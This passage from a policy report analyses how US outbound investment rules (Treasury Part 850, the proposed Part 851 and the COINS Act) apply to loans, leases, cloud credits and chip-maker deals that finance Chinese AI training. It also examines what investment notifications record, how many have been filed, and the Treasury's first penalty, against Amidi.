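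All three deals finance American companies, so Part 850 wouldn't apply even if it covered every loan. But they show how much of the money for a training cluster can come from people who own no shares in the developer. Most of the CoreWeave lenders named here are funds rather than banks, so a similar group lending to a Chinese company could not rely on the exception for bank syndicates.

### Central banks on AI borrowing

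Central banks have begun to measure this borrowing because it could threaten financial stability. The Bank of England's December 2025 *Financial Stability Report* cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years. The Bank expected about half to come from external finance, mostly debt. It also warned that as links between AI companies and credit markets grow, a fall in asset prices could cause losses on loans.

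The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published *Financing the AI boom* by Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees in January 2026. The paper estimates that private credit funds had more than $200 billion in outstanding loans to AI-related companies, or almost 8% of all their lending, up from less than 1% in the past.

These figures cover more than frontier training, and they don't separate loans to Chinese developers from the rest. Private credit is also harder to observe than publicly traded bonds, because a fund can negotiate a loan with one borrower and hold it until repayment. Leases add to the difficulty because a tenant's balance sheet generally includes the rent it has committed to pay, but not all the debt of the vehicle that owns the building.

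### A data centre in Malaysia

Suppose the vehicle in the earlier example is a Malaysian company, wholly owned by a Singapore firm with no Chinese owners. American funds lend the vehicle the $160 million. It installs the 5,000 chips in Johor and leases all of them to the Hangzhou developer. Assume that export controls permit the arrangement.

The borrower is the Malaysian vehicle, not the developer. The vehicle isn't a person of a country of concern and doesn't develop AI. All its revenue comes from a covered foreign person, but that alone doesn't satisfy the holding-company test, because an ordinary lease gives the vehicle, as landlord, no stake in its tenant or power over the tenant's management.

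The American funds therefore have nothing to report. Treating the loan as an indirect loan to the Hangzhou developer wouldn't change this, because a plain direct loan to the developer wouldn't be covered either.

Whether Part 850 prohibits a deal can depend on who owns the data-centre vehicle and on the terms of the loan. The rule prohibits covered transactions with Chinese-owned companies that install sufficiently powerful supercomputers, even if those companies develop no AI. One threshold is 200 petaflops, or 2×10¹⁷ operations a second, in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet or less. An H100 performs about 6.7×10¹³ such operations a second, so roughly 3,000 of them would reach the threshold if they fit in that space.

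| Borrower | Loan | Part 850 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle owned by the Singapore firm | Plain | Outside |
| Vehicle owned by the Singapore firm | With a share of the vehicle's profits | Outside |
| Vehicle 60% owned by the Hangzhou developer | Plain | Outside |
| Vehicle 60% owned by the Hangzhou developer | With a share of the vehicle's profits | Prohibited if the cluster counts as a supercomputer |
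| The Hangzhou developer itself | With a share of its profits | Notifiable |

Part 851 would prohibit the loan in the last row, which assumes that the developer's largest model is still just below 10²⁵ operations. Part 851's direction-or-control test might also cover a vehicle that the developer didn't own but could direct by contract. A lease that let the tenant decide how the vehicle ran its business could raise that question, but a plain loan to the vehicle would still not be covered under the act's test.

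Location matters more to an American owner than to an American lender. If an American company builds a data centre in Inner Mongolia knowing that it will enable a Chinese tenant to start training large models, the rules on new operations in China may require the company to report the project or abandon it. Those rules do not cover the same project in Johor.

Bridge Data Centres, a Singapore-based operator backed by the American firm Bain Capital, has reportedly rented space in Johor to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Under Part 850, an American parent's duties extend to a landlord it controls only when the landlord makes a covered transaction. Renting out space isn't one, because the tenant pays the landlord. Part 850 therefore produces no record of who financed the buildings or what the tenant does in them.

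### Whether to cover plain loans

The argument for covering plain loans is that they pay for the same chips as equity. In the Malaysian example, the lenders provide four times as much money as the owners, so a rule limited to equity would miss most of the finance even if the vehicle were Chinese. And if American investors can't buy a developer's shares but can lend to it, the developer may borrow most of what it would have raised by selling shares.

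Lenders can use covenants to limit what a company spends, and they gain considerable influence when a borrower gets into difficulty. A first loan from a well-known American institution might also provide some of the intangible benefits associated with equity, by signalling to other lenders that the developer is creditworthy.

But most lenders have little reason to recruit engineers for a borrower or introduce it to customers, and some have no contact with it. Commenters told the Treasury that people who buy loans from other lenders can't see the original due diligence on the borrower or negotiate covenants with it. They also noted that these purchases give the borrower no new money, which is a good reason to leave them out of a rule meant to trace finance.

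Reporting could be expensive. In 2024 the Treasury estimated that each notification would take 50 hours to prepare, at $221 to $290 an hour, or about $11,000 to $14,500. At that rate, if a rule for plain loans produced 5,000 reports a year, lenders would spend 250,000 hours on them, compared with the Treasury's upper estimate of 31,800 hours for all direct work under Part 850. Under the COINS Act, the Treasury should minimise compliance costs and adopt the least burdensome alternative that achieves its aims, according to the text on CustomsMobile.

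This is a strong objection to reporting every loan, but a narrower rule could avoid most of the burden. The Treasury could require reports only of new loans above $50 million that finance AI chips or data centres, and ask each syndicate's agent to file one report for all the lenders. Two hundred such reports would take 10,000 hours at the Treasury's rate of 50 hours each. The form would have to name the main tenant as well as the borrower, because a report on the Malaysian vehicle that omitted the Hangzhou developer would be little use.

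Such a rule might still reveal very little American lending, because Chinese developers can borrow from Chinese banks. Nobody has published a reliable total for American loans to these developers or their landlords, which makes a ban on plain loans hard to justify at present. There is a better case for collecting reports for a limited period and then deciding whether the amounts merit further attention.

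### What filings and registers already show

Other disclosure rules already make some of this information public. American listed companies report their debts, major lease commitments and significant guarantees to the Securities and Exchange Commission. CoreWeave's filings, for example, describe its main loans and the assets that secure them. Business development companies list their individual loans, so a reader can sometimes find a private company's loans in its lenders' accounts.

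Private bond sales require less disclosure. Beignet could sell its bonds to large institutions without publishing a full prospectus, although Meta still had to account for its own lease and guarantee. A private Malaysian vehicle with private lenders would have no reason to file anything with the American regulator.

Public registers of secured lending can fill part of this gap. US states record creditors' claims on a company's assets. These records generally list the borrower, the creditor and the collateral, but not always the amount. Malaysia keeps a register of charges over its companies' property. China's public register of security over movable property also covers many equipment leases.

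Supervisors have more detailed data that they don't publish. The European Central Bank's AnaCredit database records individual loans by euro-area banks to companies, and the Federal Reserve collects similar data on large commercial loans from the biggest American banks. Neither fully covers lending by private credit funds. The US Treasury also collects figures on American banks' claims on foreigners, but only as totals by country and type of borrower. If a bank made the loan in the Johor example, these figures would count it as a claim on Malaysia and wouldn't link it to Hangzhou.

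## Cloud credits and rented compute

A cloud provider can finance an AI developer with computing instead of cash. If the provider supplies $50 million of computing and takes shares as payment, the developer can train a model as if it had raised the cash. Part 850 covers that exchange when the provider is American and the developer is a covered foreign person. It usually does not apply if the provider gives the computing away or sells it at half price.

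Credits are one of several ways to pay in compute. In a tied investment, the provider buys shares in the developer with cash, and a contract requires the developer to spend part of that cash on the provider's cloud. A discount is worth the difference between the developer's price and what it would have paid elsewhere. Prepayment reverses the direction of financing, because a developer that pays today for chips it will use next year is in effect lending to the provider, which can use the money to buy them.

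### A $1 billion investment, mostly in compute

Suppose a cloud provider invests $1 billion in a developer, paying $300 million in cash and $700 million in credits that the developer can spend at the provider's list price of $3.50 per chip-hour. The credits buy 200 million chip-hours, or about 2.9×10²⁶ FLOP at the chip speed assumed in the background section. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours, so the credits from one investment could supply most of a very large training run.

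The value of the investment depends on the price per hour. The prices below are illustrative.

| Basis for valuing a chip-hour | Price | Value of the credits | Whole investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's list price | $3.50 | $700 million | $1 billion |
| What a large customer could negotiate elsewhere | $2.50 | $500 million | $800 million |
| The provider's full cost, including the chips | $1.50 | $300 million | $600 million |
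| The provider's extra cost if the chips would otherwise sit idle | $0.20 | $40 million | $340 million |

Each figure is reasonable for some purpose. The developer cares most about the second row, because it shows how much cash the credits save. The provider's shareholders would want to know the third or the fourth, and the first will probably appear in press releases.

Expiry dates also complicate the valuation. If the credits lapse after two years, the developer has to run about 11,400 chips continuously to use them all, and any chip-hours it doesn't need are worth nothing to it.

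A tied investment can have almost the same economic effect but looks different in the accounts. The provider transfers the full $1 billion, and over the next few years $700 million comes back as payment for cloud services. An estimate of the money going into AI that adds the provider's investment to its cloud sales will count the $700 million twice.

### Microsoft, Amazon and Google

Companies rarely publish these contracts. The best public account is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency. The FTC can demand documents from companies to study a market, and in January 2024 it sent such demands to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet. The report presents the findings and also collects the amounts that the companies and the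 press had made public.

| Partnership | Investment | Developer's commitment to buy cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, excluding any commitment that came with the latest $4 billion invested |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Anthropic had promised to spend more with Google than Google had agreed to invest in it. FTC staff call this "circular spending" and suggest that it may have helped the cloud companies limit their possible losses. One provider reasoned internally that it could resell the infrastructure or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

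The investment column includes commitments as well as payments. Google's total includes an agreement to invest "up to" $2 billion. Microsoft disclosed "total funding commitments" of $13 billion in a securities filing, and a year later reported that it had paid $11.6 billion of this. Counting the full $13 billion as cash already received would overstate what OpenAI had to spend.

At least one cloud company has said publicly that its investment and the spending commitment were separate and that different teams negotiated them. Documents that FTC staff obtained suggest that several of the companies saw the two as linked. One company listed the opportunity for a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

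Discounts make the computing even harder to value. Google advertised a discount of around 56% to customers who committed to certain AI chips for three years, which means a dollar buys about 2.3 times as much computing as at list price. FTC staff found that some partner discounts were significantly larger than certain advertised ones, but they did not disclose the rates and had not studied what other big customers negotiated privately. The developers could also spend the committed money on answering users' questions or storing data, so even the complete contracts would not show how much paid for training.

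The partnerships have since grown much larger. In January 2025, FTC staff knew of no public disclosure about the nature of Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft announced that it held roughly 27% of the company, a stake it valued at about $135 billion. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

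Amazon also became an investor in OpenAI in February 2026, promising $50 billion, of which $35 billion depended on conditions. OpenAI expanded its contract with Amazon's cloud business by $100 billion over eight years. In April, Amazon invested another $5 billion in Anthropic and said it might add up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Google was reportedly planning to invest $10 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $30 billion later.

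The term "circular spending" fits these newer deals less well. Anthropic's commitment to Amazon is about three times the total Amazon has invested or may invest in it. OpenAI's new commitment to Microsoft is about 18 times the investment in the table. The developers will have to get most of this money from revenue, borrowing or other investors. The commitments help the cloud companies even before anyone pays, because a long contract with a large customer makes it easier to borrow for chips and buildings.

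### Chip makers that fund their customers

A chip maker can invest in an AI developer that uses the money to buy or rent the chip maker's products. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, which would run on Nvidia systems. Nvidia's investment could therefore return to it through chip sales to Microsoft, even if Anthropic bought no chips itself.

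Nvidia has also supported a cloud provider, CoreWeave, by committing to buy capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others. CoreWeave disclosed the order, initially worth $6.3 billion, in September 2025. Nvidia may never have to pay much, but the commitment reduces the risk for anyone who lends CoreWeave money to buy more chips.

In October 2025, AMD, a competitor of Nvidia, gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each, in stages that depend partly on how many AMD chips OpenAI deploys. If the share price rises, OpenAI can sell the shares and use the proceeds to pay for the chips.

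An arrangement like AMD's would fall outside the outbound rules even if the customer were Chinese, because the American company would acquire no interest in the customer. Inbound screening or export controls might still apply. If Nvidia bought shares in a Chinese developer, the outbound rules would apply as usual, whatever the developer bought with the money.

### Alibaba and Moonshot

Moonshot AI is a Chinese developer of language models. According to its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report*, Alibaba invested about $0.8 billion in Moonshot during the year to March 2024 for preferred stock amounting to about 36% of Moonshot's equity. Press reports said that Alibaba provided part of the investment as cloud credits.

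Alibaba's description neither confirms nor contradicts those reports, because it gives a single total without dividing it into cash and credits. The word "invested" could cover both, since a company can properly describe credits as an investment if it receives stock for them.

The split between cash and credits affects Moonshot's implied valuation. Paying $800 million for 36% values the company at $2.2 billion. If half the payment had been credits, and Moonshot could have rented the same computing elsewhere for 60% of their face value, it would have received the equivalent of $640 million, implying a valuation of $1.8 billion. The South China Morning Post's *Alibaba emerges as major backer of high-flying Chinese start-up Moonshot AI* (2024) reported that Tencent was in talks to join a new round at a valuation of $3 billion. Some of the apparent rise between the two rounds could therefore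 come from how Alibaba priced its computing.

Part 850 didn't exist when Alibaba bought the stake, and Alibaba isn't a US person anyway. American money may still have contributed, because Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Americans who bought newly issued shares helped fund the company that built the cloud. Under the exception for publicly traded securities, an ordinary purchase of those shares would not have to be reported today.

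### Credits in exchange for shares

Suppose an American cloud company offers the Hangzhou developer $50 million in credits for 5% of its shares. In its published answers, the U.S. Treasury describes the relevant type of covered transaction as "the acquisition of equity or a contingent equity interest". This wording doesn't require payment in cash, so the exchange is a covered transaction. Because the developer's largest model took 9.6×10²⁴ operations to train, the cloud company may go ahead but must notify the Treasury.

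Taking a warrant instead of shares would lead to the same result, since a warrant is a contingent equity interest. So would a tied investment, in which the cloud company pays $50 million in cash and the developer agrees to spend it on computing.

A credit deal closes when the cloud company receives its shares, but the developer may spend the credits over the following three years. At $2 per chip-hour, $50 million buys 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times the prohibition threshold. The developer could therefore use credits from a notifiable deal to train a model that would make the next such deal illegal. If the parties had agreed at the outset that the credits would pay for that model, the first deal would probably have been prohibited too, given the Treasury's position on companies that raise American money specifically for covered work. Cash investments can create the same timing problem,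 but less visibly.

### Credits without shares

If the cloud company sells the developer $50 million of computing at the normal price, the programme doesn't cover the sale. In a published answer about technology licensing, consulting and procurement contracts, the Treasury said that activities outside the definition of a covered transaction are not subject to the programme "except where they are undertaken to evade or avoid" the rules. The answer doesn't mention cloud services, but a sale of computing is no closer to a share purchase than a consulting contract is.

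Cloud companies often give start-ups free credits in the hope of winning long-term customers. A company that does this without receiving an interest in the developer still hasn't made one of the listed transactions. A gift of $50 million would certainly attract questions. If a side letter promised the provider shares once the developer had moved to Singapore, the Treasury could treat the gift as evasion, and the promise might itself be a contingent equity interest.

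It is less clear whether Part 850 covers revenue sharing. FTC staff reported that the American partnerships gave cloud companies a share of some of their partners' revenue. If an American provider supplied computing now and the developer repaid it later from its profits, the arrangement would look much like the profit-sharing loans that Part 850 covers. If the provider kept 20% of what customers paid to use the developer's models through its platform, the arrangement would look more like a sales commission. The Treasury doesn't explain in its answers how to distinguish the two.

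| What the American company provides | What it receives | Part 850 | Part 851 as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits | Shares or warrants | Covered | Prohibited |
| Cash the developer must spend on its cloud | Shares | Covered | Prohibited |
| Computing, with payment due later | The price plus fixed interest | Outside | Outside |
| Computing, as a form of loan | A share of profits | Covered | Prohibited |
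| Computing at a discount | The discounted price | Outside | Outside |
| Free credits | Nothing | Outside | Outside |
| Warrants for its own shares | Orders for chips | Outside | Outside |

Because Part 851 covers investment, a provider can supply a Chinese developer with the same number of chip-hours with or without a duty to report, depending on what it asks for in return. The rule would therefore give providers a reason to sell compute under ordinary contracts instead of taking shares. If the government objected to the training itself, it would then have to use export controls to address those contracts.

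### Contracts that accompany a covered deal

The COINS Act's exception for secondary transactions covers more than bank lending. Pillsbury's examples include certain contractual arrangements and the procurement of material inputs. A&O Shearman's *Treasury Proposes Significant Expansion Of U.S. Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) lists "secondary" transactions among the new or expanded exceptions in Part 851.

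Suppose an American company forms a joint venture with a Chinese maker of ordinary chips, a kind of deal that would stay notifiable. The venture rents computing from an American cloud provider to simulate its designs. The provider would not have to file its own report, because the joint venture is the covered transaction and the rental contract is secondary to it.

According to Holland & Knight, the exception would not cover contracts to transfer technology or technical knowledge. This limit would matter for partnerships like those FTC staff examined. At least one provided for employees to work inside the partner company, and one respondent called such employees "the primary vehicle" for transferring information about intellectual property and technology. The partners also planned to design chips together. Renting out servers transfers much less knowledge, although a provider's engineers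 may well advise a large customer on how to keep thousands of chips working together.

Losing the exception would not turn a plain cloud contract into a covered transaction. But Holland & Knight points out that Part 851 would cover joint ventures whether or not the partners form a new company. An American provider and a Chinese developer that agreed to build a model together, with shared staff and revenue, might have a joint venture without exchanging shares. If so, they could not rely on the exception for the parts of their agreement that transferred knowledge.

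The Treasury has asked for comments on the scope of "contractual arrangements". Cloud providers would benefit from knowing whether routine technical support counts as a transfer of knowledge, and whether a contract that combines support with chip rental loses the exception entirely or only for the support. For AI, the answers would matter mainly in deciding which partnerships are joint ventures, since a prohibited share purchase would remain prohibited regardless of how the accompanying cloud contract was classified.

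### Rules on renting chips to foreign customers

Export controls deal with rented compute more directly, but they developed around shipments of goods. A company generally needs a licence to send Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, but nothing is shipped to China when a developer in Hangzhou uses chips in Malaysia over the internet.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, warned in May 2025 guidance that a supplier may need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider if it knows that the provider will use them to train models for a company headquartered in China, and that the models will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Americans who support such training may also need a licence. The guidance interprets existing rules and doesn't ban renting chips to a Chinese company for an ordinary commercial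 model. A provider that knows little about the model's purpose may not need a licence.

Mondaq's *Treasury Releases Text Of Proposed Rule To Regulate Semiconductor Manufacturing, AI* (2024) lists planned regulation of American companies that supply cloud infrastructure to foreign persons among several measures meant to complement outbound screening. The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal would require American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, and to make sure that foreign resellers did the same. Providers would also have to report to the department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could assist malicious cyber activity.

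The proposal relied on a 2021 executive order for the identity checks and a 2023 order for the training reports. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025 but left the 2021 order in place. No final rule appears to have followed, so American cloud companies have no general duty to tell the government that a Chinese customer has started a large training run.

Congress has considered closing the gap for remote use. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, after passing an earlier version in 2024. The bill would let the Commerce Department require a licence when certain foreign persons use controlled chips over a network, but would not itself prohibit any rental. The Senate does not appear to have passed it.

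### What a cloud provider knows

If the Hangzhou developer rented the 4,000 chips for its main model from an American provider for 80 days, the provider would have records of the 7.68 million chip-hours used, the dates, the location of the chips and the name on the account. At $2 per chip-hour, it would also have records of about $15.4 million in payments. An investor who bought shares in the developer a year earlier might have none of this information.

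The provider can use the records to estimate training compute. Running at peak speed, the chips could have performed at most 2.7×10²⁵ operations. Whether the developer used more than 10²⁵ depends on utilisation, which the provider may be able to estimate from the chips' power use. The provider can often guess the purpose too, because a training run tends to keep thousands of closely connected chips busy for weeks. But if a developer divides its work between two providers, or rents through a reseller in Singapore, each company has only some of this information.

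A cloud provider usually doesn't know who funded its customer. The proposed identity checks would have covered the source of payment, but that is normally just a bank account or a card. A transfer from a developer's account in Hangzhou looks the same whether the money came from an American fund, a Chinese bank or the developer's own customers. The names of beneficial owners would identify some investors, but many hold stakes too small to count as beneficial owners under such rules.

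Of the financing methods compared here, credits exchanged for shares connect an investor most closely to particular chip-hours, because the investor is also the compute provider. Its records show what it received for the credits and which computing jobs used them. Unlike cash, which is pooled with the developer's other money, credits can be spent only on the provider's services. Whether the credits financed training can still be disputed, since credits spent on answering customers' questions free up cash for training elsewhere.

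The partnerships that FTC staff examined gave cloud companies access to their AI developer partners' performance and financial data. A provider with that access might be able to identify the developer's other funders. Most cloud customers have no such arrangement and would be reluctant to agree to one.

### Privacy, cost and lost business

A cloud provider can tell from a customer's usage records when the customer is training a new model and roughly how large the model is, which competitors would like to know. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computers and also develop models, and FTC staff were already concerned that these companies might use sensitive information from their partners to build competing products. A rule that made providers ask every customer about its investors would increase that risk and could conflict with privacy laws in the customer's own country. It would be safer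 for customers to report their funding directly to the government and for providers to report only chip-hours and dates.

A provider's compliance cost depends mostly on how many customers the rule covers. Large providers have huge numbers of customers, almost none of whom will ever train a frontier model. If verifying one foreign customer took half an hour, a provider with 100,000 of them would need 50,000 hours. A reporting threshold of one million chip-hours in three months would exclude nearly all of these customers. At $2 per chip-hour, a customer would reach the threshold by spending $2 million, about a seventh of the cost of a training run at Part 850's prohibition threshold. Customers could stay below the reporting threshold by dividing their work among several accounts, so providers would need to add up usage across the accounts of related companies.

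The objection that reporting rules would drive away business is harder to answer. A Chinese developer that dislikes American rules can rent from Alibaba, or from a provider in the Gulf or Southeast Asia with no American parent. The American provider then loses the revenue, and the government loses the records it hoped to collect. The shortage of advanced chips gives American companies some bargaining power for now, and US export controls may apply to American chips in foreign data centres. That power will shrink as Chinese chips improve. A licensing requirement would probably drive away more customers than a reporting rule, because licensing causes delay and an application can be refused. A customer with nothing to hide may accept reporting in exchange for better hardware.

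## What notifications record and how much of the money they have caught

An American fund that makes a notifiable investment in a Chinese AI developer has 30 days after closing to report it through the Treasury's online system. The report describes the investor, the developer and the deal in some detail, but it does not have to mention any training run.

### The contents of a notification

Section 850.405 of the rules, reproduced in U.S. Treasury's *Content of notifications*, lists what the investor must provide:

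- its own name, location and ultimate owner, with a chart of its parents and any controlled foreign entity in the deal;
- the commercial rationale for the deal, and why it is a covered transaction;
- the completion date, the total value in dollars, how the investor calculated that value, and what it paid with (cash, securities, other assets or cancelled debt);
- the shares, votes and board seats that it and its affiliates hold afterwards, and any agreement or option to invest more;
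- the company's location, parents and ultimate owner, and the names of its directors, officers and managers;
- the covered work the company does, and the known uses and users of its products.

The investor's chief executive or another authorised person certifies the answers. If the investor can't obtain an item, it must explain why and describe its efforts, then supply the item within 30 days of getting it. An investor that learns only after closing that a deal was covered has 30 days from then to file, and must explain why it didn't know earlier.

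According to U.S. Treasury's *Undertaking A Notifiable Transaction*, investors must also state on the online form whether the deal is related to an earlier one, such as a previous purchase of shares in the same company, and give the number of any earlier notification. This lets officials connect successive investments in one developer.

An investor may get only an automatic receipt in reply, but officials read at least some of the filings. Torres Trade Law's *Outbound Enforcement Has Started; Treasury Contacting U.S. Investors* (2025) quotes a former CFIUS official, now a lawyer in private practice, who confirmed that the Treasury was sending investors comments and questions about their notifications.

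### Use of the money, compute and other investors

None of the required items covers how the developer will spend the money, how much compute it uses or who else invested in the round, though some come close.

| Needed to trace a training run | Nearest required item | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer will spend the money on | The commercial rationale for the deal | The investor's reasons for buying, which need not include training |
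| How much compute the developer uses | The description of its covered work | That a model passed a threshold, but not by how much |
| Who else invested | Charts showing the company's parents and "other relevant persons" in the deal | The controlling owners, but not necessarily the minority investors |

The form does not require a figure for training compute, which is a serious gap. If an investor reports a deal only because the company trained a model with more than 10²³ operations, that model may have cost anywhere from $140,000 to almost $14 million to train, at $2 per chip-hour. The investor should already have an estimate of the compute, since it had to establish that the model was below the prohibition threshold. Investors in chip companies must identify the technology node (the generation of the manufacturing process), and a similar item for training compute would have added one number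 to the form.

The item on payment is more helpful. A cloud company that buys shares with credits has to describe what it paid and explain how it valued the deal. The Treasury could then see whether $50 million in credits was valued at list price or at the price a large customer would pay.

The investor's files probably contain much of the missing information. Anyone who files a notification must keep a copy and the supporting documents for ten years, and provide the documents to the Treasury on request. The Treasury's list of these documents includes pitch decks, offering memorandums, side letters, investment agreements and due diligence materials. A pitch deck often includes a start-up's plans for the money, and an investment agreement may list the other investors in the round. The Treasury can also require any person to give information under oath about a transaction subject to Part 850.

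With these powers, officials could investigate one developer's funding in depth if they already had a reason to. They would find it much harder to search a hundred sets of documents for everyone who helped pay for large training runs. A pitch deck also shows planned rather than actual spending. If the developer said it would spend $20 million on training and then spent it on salaries, the investor wouldn't have to correct the notification.

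Outsiders can't do this work because the U.S. Department of the Treasury keeps the notifications confidential. It may share them with Congress, other US agencies and, where they are important to national security, allied governments. It may also publish anonymised data, or disclose particular information if an official of assistant secretary rank or above decides this is in the national interest. The Treasury could therefore publish the number of AI deals, their total value and the range of training compute involved without naming an investor, though it would have to collect the compute figures first.

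### What the proposal would add

Part 851 would require more information about notifiable deals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Treasury Department Releases Proposed Rule Significantly Expanding US Outbound Investment Restrictions* (2026). The National Law Review also mentions expanded data requirements. The extra information would do little to help trace AI training, because the proposal has no notifiable tier for AI.

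The proposal might still require some AI reports. The National Law Review lists its procedures, which include notices of knowledge acquired after a transaction. If an American bought shares in a Chinese software company after a diligent inquiry and later discovered that it had already been developing an AI system at the time, the investor might have to tell the Treasury. Such reports would come from investors whom a company had misled or whose inquiries had failed, so they would be a poor sample of American investment in Chinese AI.

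### About 100 notifications in 21 months

In October 2026 the U.S. Department of the Treasury said it had received about 100 notifications of investments in chips and AI since the programme began. They came from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks, individual investors and entrepreneurs. The Treasury didn't say how many concerned AI or how much money they covered.

The figure is about 57 a year, roughly half the number of deals that the U.S. Treasury's own estimate might suggest. In 2024 the Treasury searched PitchBook, a commercial database of private deals, and found about 318 investments by 180 American investors in Chinese chip, AI and quantum companies from 2021 to 2023. That is an average of 106 deals and 60 investors a year. The average for investors is too low if some of them made deals in more than one year, because the search counted each investor only once.

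At 106 deals a year, 21 months would have produced about 186 deals. The Treasury considered even that rate a lower bound, and it tripled its annual figures to 318 deals and 180 investors when estimating the cost of the rules. The tripling was an allowance for missing data, so 106 is the better basis for comparison.

Even that comparison is rough. PitchBook's deals included some that Part 850 now prohibits, such as investments in quantum computing. They probably also included AI companies whose work Part 850 doesn't cover. But a search for equity investments would miss some joint ventures and new operations in China that investors must report. A convertible note can also produce two notifications for one payment.

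Deterrence could explain some of the shortfall. One commenter on the 2024 draft predicted a chilling effect because investors would struggle to tell notifiable deals from prohibited ones. The Treasury expected investors to abandon very few permitted deals. But it estimated that preparing a notification costs between $11,000 and $14,500, which is negligible for a $50 million purchase and considerable for a $100,000 one. Among permitted deals, investors are therefore most likely to have dropped small early investments.

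American investment in China was also falling before the government issued the programme's rule, so the rule itself can't have started the decline. Part of the earlier fall could still be deterrence, because investors may have anticipated restrictions. The estimate starts from 2021, which was an exceptionally good year for venture capital.

Some investors have failed to report. The U.S. Department of the Treasury says it has been monitoring investments that may have been prohibited or that nobody reported, and it has fined one investor so far. The number of other missing reports is unknown.

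The Treasury could narrow the explanations by repeating its PitchBook search for 2025 and 2026. If it still found about 106 relevant American deals a year, falling investment couldn't explain the shortfall, and officials could compare each deal with the notifications. If the number had dropped to 57, they could check whether British or Japanese investors, whom the American rules generally don't bind, had also made fewer deals. A similar fall among them would suggest that the cause was the Chinese market rather than the deterrent effect of the American rules. Until someone publishes this comparison, nobody can tell from the count of notifications what share of covered deals investors report.

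### The Amidi penalty

Amidi LLC is the American parent of Plug and Play Tech Center, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm and start-up accelerator, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Issues First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). On 19 April 2025, a Chinese fund that Amidi controlled invested $92,478 in Shanghai Qiongche Intelligent Technology, known as Noematrix. Noematrix is a private company that develops robotics and "embodied" AI, which operates physical machines.

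Part 850 had been in force for three and a half months. The fund was Amidi's controlled foreign entity, so Amidi had to notify the Treasury by 19 May 2025 but didn't. The Treasury fined Amidi $200,000 in July 2026 and announced the penalty on 7 October. The National Law Review's *Treasury Announces First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) points out that the fine was for the missing notification. The Treasury's announcement doesn't indicate that the investment itself was illegal.

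The Treasury didn't say which part of the rules made the deal notifiable. Legal 500's *Treasury's First Outbound Investment Penalty* (2026) suggests it was the provision on AI systems intended to control robots, which has no compute threshold. If so, the programme's best-documented deal may have involved a company that never trained a large model. At $2 per chip-hour, Amidi's $92,478 would rent enough chips for about 6.7×10²² operations, which is below the lowest compute threshold.

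Law firms have emphasised that the fine was more than twice the investment, but it was about 53% of the maximum the Treasury could have imposed. Mondaq's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under The Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) gives the maximum as $377,700 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. Twice Amidi's investment was $184,956, so the $377,700 limit applied.

Treasury hasn't explained how it chose that figure. Its enforcement guidance lists factors such as harm to national security, negligence or intent, cooperation with the investigation and the quality of a company's compliance procedures, according to Mondaq's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty For Violation Of The Outbound Investment Security* (2026).

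A fine of this size can make reporting worthwhile even for small deals. If reporting costs $14,500 and the penalty for not reporting is $200,000, an investor who cares only about money should report once the chance of getting caught exceeds about 7%. Many investors would report anyway, to obey the law and protect their reputations. But an investor who has never heard of the rule won't weigh the fine, and Amidi's failure could have been an oversight in a distant subsidiary.

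### How the Treasury finds unreported deals

The Treasury said it found the Noematrix deal through its "regular and ongoing compliance and market monitoring efforts", according to WilmerHale. Mondaq infers that Amidi probably hadn't reported itself. The Treasury may draw on information from other agencies, public sources, other investors' notifications and tips, for which it has a dedicated email address. It hasn't said which of these led it to Amidi.

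The case shows that the Treasury can find a small investment in a private Chinese company, even when the buyer is a foreign subsidiary, which is more than a sceptic might have expected from a new programme. It also suggests that investors cannot count on avoiding attention by staying under $100,000.

But this deal may have been relatively easy to find. A Chinese fund bought into a company incorporated in Shanghai, and China's company registers generally name the shareholders of such companies. Commercial databases copy the registers and track funding announcements. An American stake in a Cayman parent might not appear in the registers or the databases, because the Cayman Islands don't publish shareholder registers. A loan or a gift of cloud credits would be even harder to spot, and officials looking for violations would have no reason to pursue one that Part 850 doesn't cover.

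A single penalty can't establish a detection rate, because the total number of unreported deals is unknown. The rate would be 10% if investors failed to report ten deals, but 0.2% if they failed to report 500. The Treasury may also have found other unreported deals and settled them without a public penalty. Congress evidently wanted more effort to find unreported deals, since the COINS Act directs the Treasury to establish a programme to identify them.

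Kharon's *What the Outbound Investment Security Program and COINS Act Mean for Businesses* (2026) notes that, under Part 851, the Treasury would probably treat a deal like Amidi's as a prohibited investment rather than a failure to file a notification. The exception for small notifiable deals wouldn't help. Kharon adds that investors couldn't stay within the exception's $50,000 limit by splitting a purchase, because they would have to total their investments over the preceding 12 months.

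### How much American money there was to trace

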